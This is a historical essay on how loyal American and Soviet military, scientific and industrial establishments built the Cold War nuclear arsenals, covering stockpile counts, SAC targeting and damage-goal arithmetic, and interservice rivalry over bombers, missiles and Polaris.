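# How Loyal Military and Scientific Establishments Built the Cold War Nuclear Arsenals

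## The arsenals and the people who built them

Between 1945 and the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union built the two largest nuclear arsenals in history. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in fiscal year 1967, and the Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the nuclear powers had made more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia had made about 97 percent of them. No other state has come close. China's military stockpile today holds about 620 warheads and France's about 290.

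The air force generals, physicists, missile engineers, budget analysts and party officials who designed, ordered and targeted these weapons were mostly loyal to their governments. By most estimates, they built far more weapons than were needed to deter an attack. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how loyal people came to build so many.

### How many warheads

The American stockpile counts are official, but the government released them late. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gave the totals for 1949 to 1961, and the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists them for every year from 1962 to 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust*, no American government had disclosed the current size of its stockpile before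 May 2010.

The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so every Soviet total is an estimate. The yearly series that most later writers use comes from Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. Their *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) takes most of its data, even on Soviet forces, from American government documents. They warned that the agencies that produced these documents often disagreed because of secrecy, different counting standards and "inter-agency politics". When nobody knew how many warheads a Soviet missile carried, they used either the most it could carry or the number in the arms treaties, though they thought it unlikely that every missile had a full load.

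Russian officials have not settled how large the Soviet arsenal was at its peak. In June 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, told Russian television that the Soviet Union had held over 40,000 nuclear weapons at the start of 1986. By September he was putting the peak at 45,000, which the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported was 12,000 more than outsiders generally believed. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) gives a peak of just over 40,700. Much of the gap between these two peaks is probably due to different definitions. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998), which draws on the Norris and Cochran series, leaves out warheads awaiting dismantlement and puts these at 4,277 on the Soviet side in 1986. Subtracting them from Mikhailov's 45,000 leaves 40,723, close to the 2005 figure.

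Ignorance accounts for the rest. In May 1992 the CIA told Congress that Russia had 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000, a margin of error larger than the American stockpile today.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | none |
| 1949 | 170 | first test |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 360 on long-range bombers and land-based missiles (partial count) |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 1,400 on long-range bombers and land-based missiles (partial count) |
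| 1986 | 23,317 | about 40,700, or 45,000 with retired warheads |
| 1990 | 21,392 | about 33,500 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

The partial counts for 1960 and 1967 come from Norris and Cochran. They leave out submarines and all shorter-range weapons, so they are not directly comparable with the American totals, but they give a sense of the early imbalance. In 1960, American factories built 7,178 warheads, nearly twenty a day. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead in numbers during the buildup at six to ten years.

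After 1967 the American total fell gradually while the Soviet total kept rising, but American factories continued to build warheads. Kristensen and Norris count more than 66,500 American warheads built in all, over twice the peak stockpile, so a large part of the work went into replacing older weapons with newer ones.

### Kinds of weapons and kinds of count

A fission weapon splits the nuclei of heavy atoms, uranium-235 or plutonium, in a chain reaction that releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb was a fission weapon that yielded about 15 kilotons, the equivalent of 15,000 tons of TNT. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion compresses and heats a second stage containing heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei then fuse and release far more energy. The biggest bombs of the 1950s yielded ten megatons (10,000 kilotons) or more, which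 fits Vaynman and Williams's description of thermonuclear weapons as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than fission weapons. Most later thermonuclear warheads have much lower yields.

The new bombs raised the combined yield of the American stockpile fiftyfold in three years, from 339 megatons in fiscal 1954 to 17,546 in fiscal 1957, according to Norris and Cochran's table. The number of warheads little more than tripled over the same period. Total yield peaked at 20,491 megatons in fiscal 1960. By fiscal 1967, when the number of warheads peaked, total yield had fallen by more than a third, to 12,786 megatons, because lighter bombs of lower yield were replacing the very large early ones. The average yield of an American warhead fell from about 1.1 megatons to about 0.4 over those seven years.

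No equally good series exists for the Soviet side, but the National Academy of Sciences holds that Soviet megatonnage was considerably higher than American in the later Cold War. *Nuclear Weapon Milestones (Part 2)* (Johnston, 2005) dates the peak in the world's total explosive yield to around 1974, a dozen years before the peak in warheads, though it is a private compilation and deserves some caution. When the arms race was at its height therefore depends on the measure used.

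Nuclear weapons are also classified by range and purpose. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as strategic if it is delivered by intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), submarine-launched ballistic missile or heavy bomber. All others are non-strategic, or tactical, including bombs for fighter aircraft, artillery shells, short-range missiles, land mines and anti-submarine depth charges. Air-defense missiles are also non-strategic, even though many of the American ones were placed around American cities to defend them.

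Much of the American peak consisted of these other weapons. Time's *Defense* reported just over 7,000 strategic American warheads during Robert McNamara's years as secretary of defense, from 1961 to 1968. The official stockpile was at least 22,229 at the end of each of those years, so at most about a third of it was strategic. The rest varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* describes Army artillery in several calibers, the Nike Hercules missile for shooting down bombers, atomic land mines, and the Davy Crockett, a launcher on a jeep or tripod that fired a warhead with a yield of 20 tons up to four kilometers. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* counts 34 types of warhead for 43 missile systems, and another six types for 13 kinds of gun.

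The Soviet arsenal came to have a similar shape. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads* reported a 1989 estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council that each side had some 13,000 warheads and bombs on long-range weapons. The council put the Soviet total at about 33,000, which leaves around 20,000 shorter-range weapons. Outsiders find these hardest to count because most of the aircraft and missiles that could deliver them could also carry ordinary explosives, so counting launchers gives little indication of how many nuclear warheads there were.

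Warheads differ in status as well as type. The American stockpile includes active warheads, which crews keep ready for use, and inactive ones, which are stored in depots without the tritium gas they need to work properly. Deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile already on missiles or at bases with the aircraft or launchers to deliver them. Retired warheads, which are still intact but awaiting dismantlement, are not part of the stockpile.

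Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 4,400 stockpiled warheads, of which 1,796 are deployed, and another 1,020 retired warheads, for a total of about 5,420. Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads in its last declaration under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

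### What the weapons were for

Governments justified these arsenals chiefly as a way to deter attack by keeping the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in return. How many weapons that requires depends on how much damage counts as unacceptable and how many weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. Cities are large, fragile and limited in number, so a force aimed at them does not need to grow indefinitely.

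Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the other side's nuclear and military forces instead of its cities. Its advocates argued that it could limit the damage to their own country and that it gave a president an alternative to killing tens of millions of civilians. But under counterforce, each new missile silo or bomber base on one side becomes a new target for the other, and a hardened silo may require more than one warhead.

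### The establishments

The Natural Resources Defense Council finds the same sequence in all five declared nuclear powers. Political leaders first decided to develop a bomb, and each country then mobilized many scientists and engineers and built huge uranium and plutonium plants, laboratories and test sites. Once the plants and commands existed, their staffs had ongoing work to do and new weapons to propose.

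In the United States, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and later its land-based missiles, had the largest nuclear role. The Navy built submarines that carried ballistic missiles, and the Army wanted nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Two laboratories designed the explosive parts of the warheads: Los Alamos in New Mexico, where wartime scientists had made the first bombs, and Livermore in California, which the government opened in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos competition. Civilian planners in the office of the secretary of defense reviewed what the services asked for. Some of the most influential planners came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of an Air Force project. Private contractors made the aircraft and missiles, including Boeing, which built 744 B-52 bombers.

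The Soviet counterparts were all state bodies. The General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces, drew up war plans and judged what the forces needed. Industrial ministries ran production. One of them, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, ran the nuclear weapons complex under a name that concealed its purpose. Powerful chief designers such as Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei led the design bureaus that developed missiles, and they competed for state orders. Two closed laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, designed the warheads. The Communist Party leadership had authority over all of these institutions.

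### Loyalty and the pressure for more

In this history, loyalty means only that an officer or engineer does not sabotage the work, has no secret aims against the state, and carries out the orders of political leaders, including orders he argued against. Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos physicist who passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence, was not loyal in this sense. A general who tells a congressional committee that his budget is dangerously small is loyal, and so is a chief designer who lobbies the Politburo for a new missile, provided both accept the decision.

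People who meet this standard can still press hard for more weapons, partly because of the duty itself. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the probability of an unprovoked nuclear strike was minimal even at the tensest moments between the two countries, yet the worst case, a surprise attack, shaped Soviet forces and their command system. It is hard to call such planning disloyal. A planner who must guarantee retaliation will allow for missiles that fail and bombers that never leave the ground, and will want a margin on top. Asking for too many weapons wastes the state's money, but asking for too few may lose the war or fail to prevent one.

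American planners likewise had reasons for the individual bombs they stockpiled. Norris and Cochran point out that early bombs could explode at only one yield each, so planners who wanted an option for every contingency needed a large stock of different types. They also describe reserve weapons for bombers that, in theory, would land after a first mission, reload and take off for another.

Some conduct is borderline under this definition of loyalty. Kristensen and colleagues write that the American military tends to favor higher, worst-case estimates when it assesses threats. An officer who picks the most alarming of several honest estimates because he sincerely believes a stronger service makes the country safer is still loyal in the sense used here, even if the choice also helps his budget. One who knowingly gives his president false figures arguably is not, since he has taken the decision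 out of the president's hands. Most of the conduct that affected the size of the arsenals fell well short of such deception.

Three explanations of the buildup follow from these possibilities, and more than one can apply to the same budget request. In the first, faithful service, the arsenals grew because planners did what their governments had asked, as they honestly understood it, and the request to deter and to be ready for the worst had no clear stopping point. In the second, organizational interest, they grew because commands, laboratories, ministries and design bureaus sought budgets, missions, prestige and their own survival, which more weapons secured. In the third, action and reaction, they grew because each state responded to what the other had built or what it expected the other to build.

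American projections of Soviet forces could be much too high. *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008) cites intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but Norris and Cochran later counted 7,154 for 1985.

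## How target lists and weapons requirements raised each other, 1945–1960

Estimates of Soviet forces affected the size of the American arsenal through what officers called weapons requirements, which were calculations of how many bombs, and aircraft to carry them, a command would need to do its job in a war. SAC made the largest of these calculations.

Intelligence officers first listed installations in the Soviet Union and its allies, such as airfields, radars, headquarters, factories and power stations. Planners chose the ones that mattered to the command's mission and grouped neighboring ones under a single aim point, since one explosion could destroy several at once. For each kind of target they set a level of damage and a probability of achieving it, and picked a weapon powerful enough to do that damage even if it landed some way off. They then allowed for bombers that would be destroyed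 at their bases by a Soviet attack, turn back with mechanical trouble or be shot down by Soviet defenses, and for bombs that would not explode. The total for all the aim points became a request for bombs and bombers.

In theory the target list determined how many weapons the military requested, but a growing stockpile also lengthened the list. When factories delivered more bombs, planners could assign them to targets they had earlier left out, and the longer list then supported a request for still more bombs. Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, called this bootstrapping. According to Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, a collection of declassified papers on the first unified war plan, Rosenberg's account centers on the growing power and independence of the Strategic Air Command and on intelligence estimates that encouraged the Air Force to demand weapons for an ever longer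 list.

### When bombs were scarce

Requests for atomic bombs began within weeks of Hiroshima. In September 1945 Army Air Forces planners estimated that the United States would need at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to cripple an enemy's ability to wage war in a single attack. The country had two at the end of that year. Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the estimates were too high because an attacker could put a city out of action without destroying all of it.

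For the rest of the decade, supply limited the plans. The planners had few bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and poor intelligence, much of it from wartime maps and captured German photographs. They aimed at big cities, which bomber crews could find and a single bomb could ruin. Trojan, a joint war plan of December 1948, assigned 133 bombs to 70 Soviet cities. Its successor a year later, Offtackle, assigned 220 bombs to 104 urban targets and held 72 more in reserve, a total larger than the stockpile at the time.

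The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 added a new kind of target. In the early 1950s American planners sorted targets into three groups: Bravo for Soviet nuclear forces, Romeo for conventional forces and Delta for cities and industry. They now had reason to assign a bomb to every base from which a Soviet bomber might fly, and they kept the cities on the list.

### Eisenhower's mandate

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 determined to hold down defense spending. Matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier would have cost far more than he was willing to spend, and nuclear weapons looked cheaper. In October 1953 he approved a policy under which, in a war, the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 by 1960. Rosenberg writes that Western reliance on nuclear weapons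 to meet both Soviet conventional and nuclear forces grew throughout 1945–1960.

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) gained the most. In his thesis, *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, Wyrick (2016), an Air Force missile officer, argues that SAC's commanders, Curtis LeMay and Thomas Power, won it the largest share of many defense budgets by presenting it as the only organization able to defeat the Soviet Union.

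Eisenhower gave SAC a mission and told the military to rely on nuclear weapons, but he did not settle how many weapons that would take. A general who calculated a large requirement could therefore fairly believe he was carrying out the president's policy.

### The 1956 study

In February 1956 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told their commands to estimate the weapons they would need in 1959. SAC submitted its estimate, more than 800 pages long, in June. The National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, published it in 2015. According to the archive's *Key Documents on Nuclear Weapons Policy, 1945-1990*, the government has never released a comparably detailed target list for any period of the Cold War.

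Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) starts from an intelligence estimate of 5,975 targets in 4,500 areas. SAC's planners proposed 3,400 aim points but could identify only 2,345 of them. The other 1,055, nearly a third, stood for installations that intelligence officers expected the Soviet bloc to build, or knew to exist but had not precisely located. SAC still wanted weapons for these aim points and insisted that they were not "reserve" weapons.

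SAC's planners ranked targets in a strict order. The first task was to win what SAC called the Air Power Battle by destroying the Soviet bloc's air forces, a category that included missile sites, nuclear storage, command centers, aircraft factories and fuel depots. The list had more than 1,100 airfields. The top two, Bykhov and Orsha in Belorussia, housed medium-range bombers that threatened Western Europe. SAC planned to hit air power targets with thermonuclear bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons, exploded on the ground wherever possible. Its planners accepted that this would spread fallout over friendly countries because they thought losing the air battle would be worse.

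SAC would then turn to the "systematic destruction" of the bloc's industry, mostly with atomic bombs of up to 160 kilotons. The planners listed more than 1,200 cities from East Germany to China, with Moscow and Leningrad first. The archive counts 179 targets in Moscow, including a penicillin factory, and 145 in Leningrad. It sometimes calls these targets aim points and sometimes installations, but they are probably installations, since SAC's 2,345 known aim points had to cover all the airfields and all the cities.

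Every city on the list also had targets in a category labeled "population". The planners gave no reason for it. Burr, who edited the archive's publication, thinks it was a legacy of an older Air Force belief that bombing could break civilian morale, and notes that Air Force leaders of the time officially ruled out intentional attacks on civilians. The locations of the population targets remain secret. The number of weapons for every target is also secret, so it is impossible to say how much this category added to the requirement.

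SAC added anti-aircraft missile and radar sites that the intelligence estimate had left out, because its bombers would have to get past them, and it planned to use Crossbow missiles only against radars. The study concedes that some low-priority targets received weapons only because a rival command had asked for it, and that several commands would strike the same high-priority airfields in case one command failed.

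The Joint Chiefs had asked for two versions, one without limits and one within a fixed supply of fissile material, equivalent to 69,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Under the limit, SAC could promise to destroy only 1,209 aim points. Even to reach that number, its planners had to ignore expected losses of bombers on the ground and count on extra weapons from the Joint Chiefs' reserves. The other 2,191 aim points depended on how much uranium and plutonium the country produced. This is good evidence that supply lengthened the target list, which is the first half of bootstrapping.

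The evidence that the lists drove production is weaker. The commands asked for more time to finish their studies, though the Joint Chiefs were due to send production guidance to the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, by July 1, 1956. The Air Force chief of staff replied that the Joint Chiefs could write the guidance without the studies, and the Chiefs granted the extension. That year, at least, they did not wait for the target lists to plan production. The stockpile grew from over 2,400 weapons in 1955 to over 12,000 in 1959.

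### The arithmetic of damage goals

The government still withholds the allowances for losses and failures that SAC used, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five things must go right for a weapon to destroy its target. The bomber has to survive at its base, avoid turning back, get past the defenses, drop a bomb that works and drop it close enough. If each happens nine times in ten, all five happen about six times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

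A single weapon therefore has a 60 percent chance of destroying the target. Two weapons both fail 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), three all fail 6.4 percent of the time, and four all fail 2.6 percent of the time. A goal of a 90 percent chance of destruction requires three weapons per target, and a goal of 97 percent requires four. Over 1,000 aim points, the stricter goal requires 1,000 more weapons.

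If each weapon has a chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, reaching a goal of *G* takes log(1 − *G*) ÷ log(1 − *p*) weapons, rounded up. Before rounding, a 99 percent goal takes exactly twice as many weapons as a 90 percent goal, and a 70 percent goal takes about half as many. Burr recounts that in February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, told McNamara, the new secretary of defense, that lowering the goal from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force and raising it to 99 percent would double it.

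Caution about the inputs has a similar effect. If four of the five specialists who supply the figures are unsure of them and each writes down 0.85 instead of 0.9, one weapon's chance of success drops from 0.59 to 0.47.

| Damage goal | Weapons per aim point at a 0.6 chance each | Weapons per aim point at a 0.47 chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 2 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 3 | 4 |
| 97 percent | 4 | 6 |
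| 99 percent | 6 | 8 |

With the cautious figures and a 97 percent goal, 1,000 aim points require 6,000 weapons instead of 3,000. No one has lied or exaggerated much, since each specialist moved his own figure by five points and whoever raised the goal could cite the consequences of missing a bomber base.

### The criteria of the first unified plan

In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs agreed on guidance for the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), the first plan to combine the nuclear forces of all the services. A joint staff wrote the plan that autumn under Power, who remained SAC's commander.

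The guidance set probabilities for delivering weapons and for damaging targets. Assurance of delivery was the chance that the weapons a target required would reach the bomb release line, where the aircraft would drop them. The Joint Chiefs set the minimum at 75 percent. The damage goals, which Burr reconstructs from a censored draft, were a 90 percent probability for each of three outcomes: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to command centers, and destruction of half the industrial floor space in the cities.

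*New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) reports that, according to declassified histories of the plan, the staff exceeded the 75 percent minimum, with assurance of delivery averaging 85 percent. Rounding up could account for part of the excess, because a planner cannot send a fraction of a bomb. If each weapon had a 0.6 chance of arriving, one would fall short of the minimum, while two would give an 84 percent chance that at least one arrived.

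The figures for the most important targets reflect the high assurance planners required, not rounding. In November 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his commanders that the planners were demanding 97 percent assurance for 202 aim points, which he thought excessive. The staff later cut that group to seven but required 95 percent for 215 others. In a June 1961 report, the Joint Chiefs confirmed the 95 percent standard for targets that directly threatened the United States. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, published the report fifty years later.

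To reach such levels, the staff assigned several weapons to the same place. The full plan covered 1,060 aim points with 3,240 weapons, about three for each. In 1956 SAC had wanted more than three times as many aim points, though its list included targets that nobody had yet found. By 1960 planners could absorb a growing stockpile without adding aim points, by assigning more weapons to each one. General George Decker, the Army chief of staff, complained that SIOP-62 was based on what the available forces could do rather than on precise objectives.

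When McNamara visited the planners in February 1961, he asked how many weapons their rules would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They said three weapons of 80 kilotons each, which together had about eleven times the yield of the 22-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. York thought the true total would be a megaton.

### Blast without fire

Part of the reason was that the planners counted only blast damage. The heat from a nuclear explosion can also start thousands of fires at once over a wide area, and these can merge into a single mass fire. Lynn Eden, a Stanford historian, studied why American planners left out fire damage. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, reports her "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage from modern nuclear weapons.

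Leaving out fire raised requirements because a factory outside the blast radius counted as undamaged even if it would have burned to the ground, so it needed another weapon or a bigger one. In the invented example, if this lowers one weapon's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.47, a 90 percent goal takes four weapons instead of three. Burke noted that the damage to wrecked Hiroshima plants that never ran again would not have met the SIOP-62 criteria. The staff also recorded every weapon that missed its target as having done no damage.

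Eden traces the habit of predicting blast damage but not fire damage to the Second World War, when Air Force analysts learned to predict how blast would affect particular kinds of buildings. They later built a numerical system for nuclear weapons on the same basis. Each new test improved the blast figures but not the understanding of fire. In 1953, testers in Nevada fireproofed a house before blowing it up so that they could measure the blast better.

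The planners could defend leaving out fire damage, because fire depends on weather and on what there is to burn, and a planner who has to guarantee destruction may reasonably ignore an effect he cannot predict. SAC's planners had also argued in 1956 that only blast worked fast enough to decide the air battle. When Burke, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates and George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, all objected to the omission in late 1960, the joint staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". The physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues showed in detail how to predict fire damage only in the 1980s, and they thought the predictions could be about as reliable as those for blast.

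In 1952 RAND analysts warned that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. In 1957 Captain John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had found that planners could use smaller weapons if they counted all the effects of each explosion. According to Morse, the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. If he was right, someone went beyond professional caution and withheld a lower estimate of the explosive power required from the people who needed it.

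### Reasons for the high numbers

Much of the rest is easier to defend. Bombs and bombers took years to build, so SAC had to plan in 1956 for whatever the Soviet Union might have in 1959. As late as October 1960, the United States did not know where the Soviets were putting their intercontinental missiles. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1959 that prevailing in a general war mattered so much that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side".

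The weapons were unreliable too. SAC expected its early missiles to miss by about two nautical miles and its bombers to miss by 3,000 feet in bad weather, and it planned to use the missiles only in support of the bombers. Phil Walton, a retired reserve captain who worked on SAC's war-planning computers in the 1970s, defended using several weapons per target in a reader's comment at Unredacted. He thought "overkill" was a term for people who knew little about nuclear planning. He recalled that only 40 to 45 percent of B-52s were on alert, and well under half of the early Atlas and Titan missiles.

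The strongest reason for requiring high assurance was that a Soviet bomber that took off could destroy an American city, and SAC did not expect to have time to inspect the damage and attack again. About 20 of Burke's 202 aim points would have survived the first attack at 90 percent assurance, compared with about six at 97 percent.

This argument only works if the United States strikes first. SIOP-62 used the same target list for a preemptive attack and for retaliation, and Kistiakowsky questioned why the plan would send five weapons to an airfield whose bombers might already have left. The Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that even a preemptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic forces.

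Admiral Roy Johnson, the joint planning staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, gave a less charitable explanation in 1980. He said SAC's officers wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because it built up the command's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson belonged to a rival service with its own missile submarines to fund, and he was recalling events from almost twenty years earlier. But Wyrick, an Air Force officer, also blames self-preservation in a command that had cut itself off from outside critics. He adds that its officers believed dogmatically in strategic bombing, so they may well have sincerely thought the country needed what SAC requested.

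## Competition among the armed services and the origin of the triad, 1947–1961

Much of the money for SAC's bombers came out of the Army's and Navy's budgets. Eisenhower tightly limited total military spending, so one service could grow only if the others shrank. In *The End of Overkill?*, Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) calculate that the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 percent in 1954 to 45 percent in 1960, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 percent to 51. They wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, and wanted to cut today's nuclear forces, but Kent (2008), an Air Force officer, gives an even higher figure in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir of his career as a planner. He puts the Air Force's share at nearly 50 percent in 1959 and says it has not passed 39 percent since 1965.

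In a speech reproduced in Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), LeMay, then SAC's commander, proposed that the services not spend a "nickel" on anything else until the country had the forces it needed for the Air Power Battle. He expected a short war and thought "token forces" would be enough for showing the flag. Officers who commanded ships or infantry could see that his plan would leave little money for their forces.

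### The admirals and the atomic bomb

The Air Force became a separate service in 1947, and a year later the service chiefs agreed that strategic air warfare was its primary function. The Navy still wanted a part in it. It planned a supercarrier that could launch bombers carrying atomic bombs, while the Air Force wanted more B-36s, the first bombers that could reach another continent without refueling. In April 1949 Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson canceled the carrier, days after workers laid its keel, and the administration kept buying the B-36.

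The secretary of the Navy resigned. That October a group of admirals told the House Armed Services Committee that the B-36 was too vulnerable, and Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie testified that bombing cities was militarily unsound and morally wrong. The administration then removed the chief of naval operations, Admiral Louis Denfeld. Newspapers called the affair the revolt of the admirals.

The moral objection did not last. By the early 1950s the Navy had carrier aircraft armed with nuclear bombs, and by 1960 its Atlantic carriers alone had 167 nuclear targets. In 1959 General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, looked for old Navy statements condemning the "indiscriminate bombing of cities" (Burr 2009, *How Much is Enough?*). His assistant found none, though Ofstie had testified publicly ten years earlier.

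The admirals had a stronger military argument than their timing suggests. In 1949 a panel under an Air Force general, H. R. Harmon, studied Trojan, the war plan that called for 133 atomic bombs. The panel concluded that even a perfectly executed attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously impair its ability to seize parts of Western Europe. The attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but only temporarily. The panel still recommended early use of the bomb, because nothing else could do comparable damage. Burr suggests that this pessimism about atomic bombing may have added to the pressure for a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test that August.

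### The missile programs

Long-range missiles gave the Army and Navy another chance at the nuclear mission. The Air Force at first concentrated on cruise missiles, which resembled aircraft, while the Army treated ballistic missiles as a kind of artillery. Early ballistic missiles would miss by miles, but a hydrogen bomb could destroy most targets even from that distance.

In 1954 a panel of scientists chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to speed up Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The Air Force did so, and a year later ordered a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Both would attack targets that the bombers of Strategic Air Command already covered. Neither the Army nor the Navy had a competing ICBM, so the Air Force got the mission unopposed.

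The services fought over missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, which could reach the Soviet Union from Europe. The Air Force proposed Thor. The Army proposed Jupiter, which its rocket engineers in Alabama designed under Wernher von Braun, and for a time the Navy was a partner. The two missiles did nearly the same job. In November 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson ruled that the Air Force would operate all land-based missiles with a range of more than 200 miles, but he let the Army go on developing Jupiter for the Air Force to use.

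The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and many Americans wrongly concluded that the Soviets led in missiles. Within two months Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, had ordered both Thor and Jupiter into production, after two years of argument over which missile to build. The Air Force put Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey.

The Navy had left the Jupiter program in 1956 to develop Polaris, a smaller solid-fuel missile that a submerged submarine could launch. Burke had already approved work on the light thermonuclear warhead it needed. The Navy's first study of the missile assumed that half the missiles fired would land more than four miles from the target. That was accurate enough to attack Moscow and other large cities but not a missile site. The study described a nuclear-powered submarine as the only launcher sure to survive "when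 deployed in small numbers". The Navy had aimed to have the submarines ready by 1965, but after Sputnik the administration gave it more money, and the first one was on patrol by the end of 1960.

The Air Force's answer was Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that crews could store ready to fire in an underground silo. It would replace Atlas and Titan, but it competed with Polaris for money. In early 1958 the secretary of defense asked the services to comment on each other's programs. Air Force officers questioned whether Polaris could hit specific targets and whether submerged submarines could receive orders, and the Army called Polaris unproven. Burke told his admirals that the Air Force was making "drastic claims" about Minuteman's low cost and early completion in order to kill Polaris. Eisenhower settled the dispute by supporting both programs. He worried about building too many weapons, but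 he was unsure what the Soviet Union would have.

The alleged missile gap made it harder for Eisenhower to choose among missile programs. Intelligence analysts, especially in the Air Force, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. They had earlier predicted a bomber gap, and when U-2 spy planes showed that it did not exist, many assumed that the Soviets had switched to missiles. Democratic senators with presidential hopes, among them John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. He knew from the U-2 flights that the Soviets had deployed few missiles, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. By the time satellites and defectors had disproved the gap, early in Kennedy's presidency, Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris all had money and supporters in Congress.

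Burke did not share the alarm. In February 1960 he told his commanders that American forces around the world could deter "even the maddest Russian", whether or not the Soviets led in missiles. His own service was nevertheless one of the main beneficiaries of the alarm.

### Finite deterrence and the Air Force's reply

Polaris gave the Navy a reason to argue that the country needed fewer nuclear weapons. In January 1957 Vice Admiral Ruthven Libby, a deputy to Burke, recommended moving the retaliatory force to sea. That December Rear Admiral Roy Johnson's planning group calculated in a report that ten weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. A Navy commander, Paul Backus, coined the name "finite deterrence" for the idea in a prize-winning essay of early 1959, and Burke adopted it in a paper for his admirals that March.

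Burke argued that the Soviets could not find submarines at sea, so a president would not have to fire first or quickly for fear of losing them. A retaliatory force, he reasoned, needed to threaten only the party's control centers and the industrial cities, because Soviet airfields and silos would be empty by the time it fired. That list of targets would not grow when the Soviet Union built more missiles. He admitted that carrying out the threat would "mean killing a lot of people", but he thought the Air Force's large ground bursts would kill many more.

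Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the Navy's 1959 figures as 100 to 200 Soviet population centers and 45 Polaris submarines, which would "come close" to the whole deterrent the country required. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* dates Burke's figure of 45 submarines to 1957. By early 1960 officials were hearing that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough "to destroy all of Russia". Forty-five submarines would carry 720 missiles, 16 each, or about three per target, which allowed for boats in port and missiles that failed. SIOP-62 also assigned about three weapons per aim point. The ratios are not strictly comparable, since a submarine in port would not fire, but they suggest that the Navy's savings came from a shorter target list rather than a lower standard of destruction.

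Maurice Stans, Eisenhower's budget director, asked defense officials why the country also needed ICBMs, SAC's bombers and overseas bases if Polaris could do all this. They told him this was "someone else's problem".

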